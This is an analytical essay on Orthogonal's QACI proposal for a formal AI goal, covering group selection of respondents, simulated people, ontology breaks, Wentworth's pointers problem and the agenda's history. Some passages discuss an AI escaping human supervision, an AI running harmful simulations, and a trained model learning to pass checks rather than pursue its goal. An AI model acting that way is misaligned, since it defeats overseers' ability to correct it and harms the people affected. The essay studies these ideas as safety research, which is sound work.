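The original proposal suggests two ways to rely less on a single week of one person's life. The AI could pick at random from many intervals with the same user, to get a wider range of that user's views. Or many people could have intervals and work on the problem together.

Using more intervals with Cindy would reduce the influence of a bad mood or an unusual week. It would also capture her answers in different circumstances, which would help a little with Dai's worry about context. It wouldn't help if her values are bad, because she would have the same values in every interval.

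Using several different people can reduce the risk from bad values, but how much depends on how they decide. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of having harmful values, picking one at random from a group of five leaves the risk at 10%. If the five decide by majority vote, the chance of a harmful majority is about 0.9%. But if each of them can veto the result, there is a 41% chance that at least one person with harmful values has a veto.

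Five colleagues from the same circle of alignment researchers may share their worst mistakes, and a vote would only confirm them. A more varied group would have fewer mistakes in common, but it would also find it harder to agree. A commenter on *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argues that agreement becomes harder the further people's values are extrapolated, and would therefore combine everyone's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. In QACI, the group could agree on some limits in week 1 and deliberate within them, although any mistake in those limits would then be locked in.

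*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* gives another reason to prefer a group. The good members will want good things for everyone, and the selfish ones may not object as long as they are left alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to members who want to hurt others.

A larger group also gives outsiders less reason to compete. If the only sure way to get the right values is to be the respondent yourself, as Morphism said, every laboratory has a reason to launch first with its own respondent. Habryka similarly argued for broad representation on the grounds that the future shouldn't simply go to whoever races fastest.

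### Finding out that you are imagined

Cindy will probably realise that she is living through a hypothetical week. In Leake's dialogue, the inventor argues for cooperating anyway. She points out that she and the other characters are fictional, and says that by the same argument they should simply go on discussing AI alignment. Another character then erases everyone's memory of the scene.

The argument depends on Cindy caring more about the world where the AI is imagining her than about her own, and she may not. Her interval ends when she saves her answer, and if a simulation of her stops at that point, so does everyone she knows. The formula sets no deadline, so she could put off saving the file to see her children grow up, and she may think she owes them that. She could also bargain by giving high scores only to successors that promise to continue her imagined world.

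The team could look for a respondent who finds the inventor's argument convincing and doesn't want to stall. But people who can calmly accept that they don't exist in the usual sense are probably unusual in other ways, and that ability would be a strange basis for choosing whose values shape the future.

### The welfare of simulated people

Nobody has to live through the imagined weeks if AI₀ can predict Cindy's answers from general knowledge about her, as Morphism expects of its successor. But if it simulates her brain in detail, the simulated Cindy may be a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. A chain of 1,000 steps with three copies at each step would contain about 57 years of her life. If the simulations also included everyone else on Earth in the same detail, the total would be about 460 billion years of human life. Most of it would be ordinary, but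 some weeks might include the launch of a hostile AI, and every week would end with the simulation stopping.

According to the original proposal, a properly designed AI would handle this problem. An AI that understands itself as part of the world would care about its own computations as much as it cares about anything else, so if Cindy's values oppose cruel simulations, the AI would avoid running them. It could even use the imagined deliberation to decide how to carry that deliberation out.

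But the AI needs to know Cindy's values before it can respect them, and it may be running simulations to learn them. It can avoid some of this circularity, because anyone can guess without a simulation that she wouldn't want people to suffer needlessly. Harder questions remain, such as how detailed a simulation has to be before anyone in it can suffer, and whether stopping it harms them. These are questions for Cindy, but a careless attempt to predict her answers could cause the harm she would have forbidden. The AI also has to recognise when it has created a simulated person. Leake's dialogue mentions that an AI which cares about the world needs to detect such beings however complicated their encoding is, and nobody knows how to do that.

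The claim also depends on a feature that the later version of QACI dropped. AI₀'s goal covers only the action it returns, so the suffering of people it simulates doesn't count. Cindy could try to discourage this by having her function subtract points for cruel simulations. But AI₀ would already have run them before returning an action, so the penalty would lower every action's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. An AI₀ that treats the scores as fixed facts would have no reason to simulate less.

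AI₁ could treat simulated people well from then on, since Cindy can require that in her scores. But it could continue the lives of the people AI₀ simulated only if AI₀'s single output included enough information about them. Developers might instead forbid AI₀ from simulating anyone in detail, but they would need a test for what counts as simulating a person. The ban would also leave AI₀ with rougher estimates of what Cindy would have said.

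## Why insist on a fully mathematical goal, and what came of that agenda?

If an AI could be trusted with the words "do what Cindy would want after long thought", QACI would need no locating programs, signatures or gigabyte of noise. They are there because the goal has to be mathematics from beginning to end. Orthogonal explained this requirement in its theory of change (an account of how a group's work should lead to the result it wants), which carado published in May 2023. The argument runs roughly as follows:

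1. Researchers should start from a plausible story in which the world survives advanced AI, and work backwards to what somebody has to build.
2. In that story, people choose the goal of the first strong agent that pursues a coherent goal. Good goals are a narrow target, so an agent whose goal nobody chose will almost certainly have a bad one.
3. To save the world, the agent has to improve itself far beyond the point where people can supervise it. Its goal must therefore stay good as its capability grows.
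4. A goal that refers to concepts inside the AI's model of the world won't stay good, because those concepts change or disappear as the model improves.
5. A mathematical expression means the same thing whatever the AI comes to believe.
6. People should therefore write a mathematical goal that would lead a reasoner with unlimited computing power to act well, and then build a limited AI that pursues it well enough.

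QACI was the group's candidate for the goal. The AI that pursues it was a separate project.

Working backwards also helped the group decide what to ignore, such as what GPT-4 wants. One reader replied that they most wanted to answer such questions, because they keep researchers in touch with reality. Orthogonal's method produces parts that are meant to fit together, which is rare in this field. But the parts are of little use if the story is wrong, and the story relies heavily on the claim that the AI has to escape human supervision to be of any help. Another reader asked why that would be true, and the post doesn't really argue for it.

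### What happens to a diamond-maximiser

The standard example for the fourth step is an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems far easier to define than happiness.

Suppose the AI's first model of the world is a list of atoms, each labelled with its element, and the bonds between them. Its utility function counts the carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI then learns that atoms contain protons and neutrons, and replaces its model with a better one that has no "carbon" label. Because the utility function depends on that label, it might give every possible world a 0, which would leave the AI with no reason to choose one action over another.

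The alternative is to rebuild "carbon" from the new parts. "A nucleus with six protons" fits all the carbon the AI has seen, while "a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons" fits about 99% of it. The rest is mostly carbon-13, which has an extra neutron. Under the narrower definition, a diamond of pure carbon-13 is worth nothing. The original goal doesn't determine which definition is right, because it contained only the label "carbon".

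This is an ontology break. An ontology here is the set of things that a model treats as existing, and the goal breaks when the things it mentions are no longer in that set. The gap would matter little for carbon-13, but if the label had been "person", it might decide whether a detailed simulation of a brain counts as a person.

An AI that cares only about a count of labelled atoms has no other purpose to consult when its picture of the world changes, so somebody has to supply the rule for reinterpreting its goal. An obvious objection is that people get through such changes easily, so an AI could too. Jewellers didn't stop caring about diamonds when physicists discovered isotopes. On this view, a goal is separate from the agent's picture of the world, and the agent reinterprets it as faithfully as it can whenever the picture changes. But jewellers had other reasons to value diamonds, such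 as hardness and sparkle, which they could use to decide what to keep.

*beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that any goal an agent can represent internally will develop together with its beliefs, and that the two are independent only when something larger than the agent defines the goal from outside. The essay is optimistic about this link, since it would narrow the range of agents that could plausibly exist. The exception fits Orthogonal's approach fairly well, because Orthogonal was trying to fix the goal from outside. Even so, the AI has to work out what the formula refers to, and that understanding is one of its beliefs, which can get worse even if the formula stays the same.

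QACI handles the discovery of protons well. The discovery changes the AI's view of which universe in the sum is ours, but it doesn't change the sum, and Cindy's file is the same string of bits under either theory. Orthogonal therefore considers data easier to point to than diamonds. The group acknowledges the drawback that the person who answers the file gets the power to decide what the AI does.

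QACI still makes an assumption about ontology, though, which is that the universe is a computation passing through a series of world-states. If no computer could run our physics, even approximately, then no starting tape describes our world. Other universes would still contribute scores, so the formula wouldn't come out as 0, and the AI would pursue those scores. The assumption is much safer than "carbon is a basic ingredient of the world", but its failure would be harder to notice.

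### Wentworth's pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has described a wider version of the difficulty, which he calls the pointers problem. He treats a person as an idealised agent who chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[ u(X) | do(A = a) ]

Here X stands for all the variables in the person's model of the world, u is what the person values, and do(A = a) means setting the action to *a* and letting the rest of the model respond. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. For example, people infer that a tree is there from the light that reaches their eyes, and they also infer whether a friend is happy.

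People care about the true values of these variables as well as their own estimates. In Wentworth's example, someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, even though they could never check. An AI that aims at people's estimates can therefore go badly wrong. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with mass graves in the news very low, but doesn't notice the graves in worlds where the news leaves them out, so the AI concludes that people prefer unreported massacres to reported ones.

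The AI can't simply use the true values of the variables in a person's model, because some of those variables may correspond to nothing in the world. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, it isn't clear what would count as success. So the AI needs to know which things in the world, if any, the person's concepts refer to. The mismatch here is between the person's model and the AI's, rather than between an AI's old and new models as with the diamond-maximiser, and what the person values is properly defined only in the person's model.

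One commenter expected a capable AI to understand what people mean by their words. Wentworth answered that understanding wasn't enough. An AI trained to make him press a button might know exactly what he means by "a fusion power generator" and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pressed the button. The commenter considered this a separate problem about the AI's motivation. Language models have since strengthened the commenter's case, because they use everyday concepts much as people do. But using a concept sensibly in conversation is easier than preserving its meaning while a superintelligence searches for its most extreme example.

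Wentworth exempts AI that purely imitates people, since its problems would mostly be those people's shortcomings. QACI partly benefits from this exemption because its formula refers to what Cindy would type, and typed characters don't have to be matched to anything in her model of the world. Cindy has to do the matching later, when she says what "happy" corresponds to in a universe made of world-states and what to do about any ghosts.

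QACI leaves the choice of translation method to the person whose answers define the goal, and that may be the right place for it. Another commenter on Wentworth's argument thought that nobody should impose a general method from outside, since people have their own views about how their values should survive a change of beliefs. People also have some experience with such changes, having repeatedly found that things they cared about didn't exist. But QACI offers no evidence that the person answering would find a good method.

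### Does morality fit into a formula?

Readers of the theory of change objected that ethics isn't mathematics. One wrote that their own morality relies on fuzzy pattern recognition, spread over many neurons, which no simple formula could capture. They wouldn't trust themselves to obey such a formula, so they saw no reason to give one to an AI. Another pointed out that there is no equation for rescuing someone from a burning house.

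QACI's formula only gives directions for finding a file and using the answer. It contains no theory of ethics and relies instead on Cindy's own sense of right and wrong, which it accesses by simulating the physics of her room, including her brain.

The objection seems to return when she has to write her answer as mathematics. But she could define the score of an action *a* as

u(a) = Rating("How good is this action, from 0 to 1? " ∥ a)

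where Rating works like Ask but returns a number. Each action then gets its own imagined Cindy, who reads it and judges it in whatever fuzzy way she normally judges things. Nothing has been compressed, because the expression contains her whole brain by reference.

This works better for a rescue plan than for the actions that matter most. Cindy could read a megabyte of English in about a day and a half, but if the megabyte is the code of a new superintelligence, she would need long chains of further calls to understand it. Pattern recognition is also reliable mainly for the kinds of cases that trained it. An AI that searches every possible megabyte for the highest rating may well find one that merely looks good to her. To guard against that, she would need explicit tests, written in the kind of mathematics that the readers doubted anyone could write.

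### Will advanced AI have a single goal?

A different commenter doubted that strong agents with one coherent goal were a workable form for generally capable AI, and thought nobody had given enough reason to assume they were. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, makes a related point in *how human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He agrees that an AI that pursues long-term aims as hard as it can would be dangerous if its motives were even slightly wrong, but says people don't need to build such systems. He thinks the AIs that human researchers most need to make safe have intermediate abilities, and can be useful without motives that would stay safe under extreme optimisation.

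If Carlsmith is right, Orthogonal was trying to solve a problem that people could put off, perhaps until they had much better AI to help. Orthogonal gives a partial answer in its theory of change, which is that even if people decline to build a strong agent, one may emerge from ordinary AI development without anybody choosing its goals. This is a good reason to worry about such agents, but it is a reason to build one only if nothing less could stop the others, and Orthogonal and Carlsmith disagree about whether anything less could.

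### Would anyone survive to see a dangerous agent?

In 2023 nobody had built a strong agent with a coherent goal, which might suggest that such agents are hard to build. The theory of change denied this. It said that in the worlds where somebody had built one without aligning it, everyone was dead, so the people still around to look would see none. This is anthropic reasoning, which takes account of the fact that only living observers make observations. (It has nothing to do with the company Anthropic.)

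Some numbers show what the argument can do. Suppose that strong agents are either easy or hard to build, and that each possibility starts at 50%. If they are easy, somebody builds one by 2023 in 90% of worlds, and if they are hard, in 10%. Someone who sees no such agent would normally conclude that the chance of "easy" is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Now suppose that everyone dies whenever an agent is built, and that observers should not count their own survival as evidence. They would see no agent whichever hypothesis is true, so seeing none is no evidence about which is true, and the chance stays at 50%.

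In a later, undated comment, Leake rejects this extreme version. People should learn something from their own existence, though less than they would if they could survive an AI takeover and report on it. In the example, that would put the chance of "easy" between 10% and 50%.

Even the extreme version of the argument only cancels evidence that strong agents are hard to build. It can't raise the probability that they are easy to build above where it was before that evidence. The theory of change went further, claiming without independent evidence that such agents were absent *because* of the dead worlds. One commenter complained that nobody can check a claim about other worlds, and added that plenty of respected researchers expected strong AI soon without needing the argument.

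AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have not caused human extinction. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) already had a separate entry for measuring how well AI acts on its own, with an estimated 10 to 50 people working on it. The theory of change described the AI of its day as barely having goals, a description that is now out of date.

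Whether these agents refute the anthropic claim depends on what "a strong agent pursuing a coherent goal" means, and the post gives no test for that. Its other remarks suggest an AI that keeps a single goal in every situation and through its own self-improvement, and that is strong enough to take over the world. The agents of 2026 mostly take on whatever task they are given, and none has taken over, so they aren't counterexamples in this sense. They do show that people can survive AIs with much more agency than those of 2023. Excluding each new system from the definition because people survived it would make the claim unfalsifiable, and it would no longer be a reason to expect anything in particular. The post's separate prediction, that agents could develop from existing methods, has held up better.

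### Getting the goal right before the launch

The longest response to the theory of change argued that no goal can be made permanently safe, because the beliefs and values of people and AIs will drift apart. Alignment would therefore have to be a continuing process of correcting that drift. The response added that even mathematics might not stay fixed, since philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about its foundations.

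The point about mathematics is probably the weakest part of this. Rival foundations of mathematics lead to the same answer about what a particular program prints after a million steps. They could lead to different answers about more exotic objects, but Cindy can avoid those.

Leake addresses the point about values in a comment on another series of posts. People's preferences about how to organise society should change, but Leake regards these preferences as means to something else. Terminal values are the things people want for their own sake and wouldn't want to lose, and they include standards for how the other preferences should change. Leake admits that actual people aren't coherent enough to have fixed terminal values and often can't tell them apart from their other preferences. The distinction may still be sound, but Cindy would have to sort a lot of preferences into the two kinds,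 and an error could become permanent.

Leake replies elsewhere that the first AI doesn't need feedback from the world, because it acts only once. It can design an extremely robust successor from limited information, and the successor can deal with whatever happens next.

The successor can correct errors about the world, but not errors in the formula that selected it. The published formula has some errors. For example, its round-trip condition admits programs that fail to restore the original world. Readers can find such mistakes while the formula is only a forum post, but after a launch they would be part of the goal. This seems to me the best argument for continual correction, because it holds even if nobody's values drift. The commenter who compared the two approaches also recommended preparing the world's institutions and computer networks for misaligned AI, however good the design looked,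 in case the designers had made a mistake.

Written specifications take nearly the opposite approach. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, is in ordinary English. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This approach allows for errors in the specification itself, which QACI's formula can't do, because people who keep control of a model can rewrite the text and train the model again. However, the constitution's effect depends on how the model interprets its words, and Orthogonal wanted to avoid that dependence. A constitution that relies on oversight is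 also most useful while people can still provide it, whereas Orthogonal looked for a goal that would be right from some level of capability upwards.

### The AI that would pursue the goal

Orthogonal never published a design for the second half of its plan, an AI that accepts any formal goal and returns actions that serve it.

Ordinary training doesn't obviously produce an AI that pursues a mathematical goal. Training a model by reward requires scoring its outputs, and nobody can compute Score for even a single action. A developer could train the model on formulas whose values a computer can check, and hope that its skill carries over to formulas that nobody can check. But the model might learn to pass the checks rather than to pursue the formula's value. These two kinds of model would behave the same way throughout training but differently when given QACI.

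Publishing a design for an AI that can pursue any formal goal would also be risky, because the same AI could pursue a careless goal, such as making the number in a certain memory cell as large as possible. That goal fits on one line, while QACI's takes pages and still has errors, so someone with the design could launch an AI with the careless goal before QACI's was ready.

When founding the group, Leake said it would be very cautious about "exfohazards", meaning information that becomes dangerous when it spreads beyond those who already have it. Posts would be unlisted by default, or "locked" in the version of the text on Leake's donation page for *Orthogonal*. Leake did not say in either version that a design exists, or that this caution is why none appeared, though in a dialogue about QACI Leake gave the danger as a reason for keeping such work private.

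In a comment on secrecy, Leake says that researchers should be free to discuss a dangerous idea if they already knew it or later find it for themselves. Someone who would have found it within a week should ideally have to keep quiet for only a week. This is a sensible way to keep secrecy from extending to every related idea, but outsiders still can't tell whether Orthogonal had a complete design, a promising fragment or nothing. The plan's justification for separating the two halves was that they would fit together, and nobody outside the group has been able to check that.

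### What Orthogonal did

Leake writes in *Orthogonal* that the group began with several researchers who intended to work full-time. Leake had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI and other threats to the long-term future. The group expected significant progress within "months to years" and hoped to run a fellowship if it could raise the money. When other organisations slowed AI development to gain time for research, Orthogonal wanted to be doing that research.

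The theory of change was that most of the worlds that survived would survive because of this plan. The plan was not expected to save more than half of possible worlds, and perhaps not even a tenth.

The work appeared mainly on the group's own website, according to *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*. Besides the theory of change, the main results were Leake and Persson's formalisation and the dialogue explaining it. In 2023, an outside survey of AI safety research, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, listed QACI under "Galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions", next to Vanessa Kosoy's much older research programme. The next year's survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, still had an entry for QACI, but the 2025 survey by Arb Research had none in its theory section.

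| Survey | Estimated staff | Money | Work listed for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 3 | At least $438,000 | The agenda post |
| 2024 | 1 to 10 | $55,000 | *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* |
| 2025 | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Both earlier surveys name the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funder. The reported figure fell from $438,000 to $55,000, but the two may not be comparable, because the first is for the group's resources and the second is for publicly announced funding in 2023 and 2024. QACI has drawn remarkably little outside criticism for a scheme intended to settle the future of the universe. The 2023 survey lists two critiques, by Hobson and Anom, and the 2024 survey lists none.

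QACI is also missing from the 2025 survey's lists of inactive agendas and of groups without public output that year. Arb Research warns that omission is not strong evidence against an agenda's relevance. The survey had also begun to group agendas more by type of solution than by who leads them, which may have made a small project easier to overlook. Still, it covers about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before, so a group publishing regularly would probably have appeared somewhere.

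The 2024 work is about the problem of forgers in simpler universes. Leake calls malignancy in the prior a "strong crux" of designing a goal, and suggests that it may depend on what the prior has to model. The prior could be used to model processes in the same multiverse as the AI, as QACI does when it searches for Cindy's desk, or processes that would output the whole text of some blog. A year after the formalisation, Leake was still working on one of its central weaknesses.

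Leake and Orthogonal appear to have made no dated public statement about QACI in 2025 or 2026, either continuing the agenda or giving it up. Leake's forum profile still lists Leake as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal.

Some undated comments by Leake suggest a greater interest in slowing AI down. Under the earlier theory of change, governance would gain a few years at most, and warnings about AI might draw more people and governments into the race. In one comment, Leake hopes that convincing just the current heads of the major AI companies might gain most of the time that such an effort could gain. In another, Leake argues that giving money to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, does more good than investing it in the chipmaker Nvidia, even if the investor plans to donate the profits to such groups later. That comment doesn't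 compare either use of money with research on formal goals.
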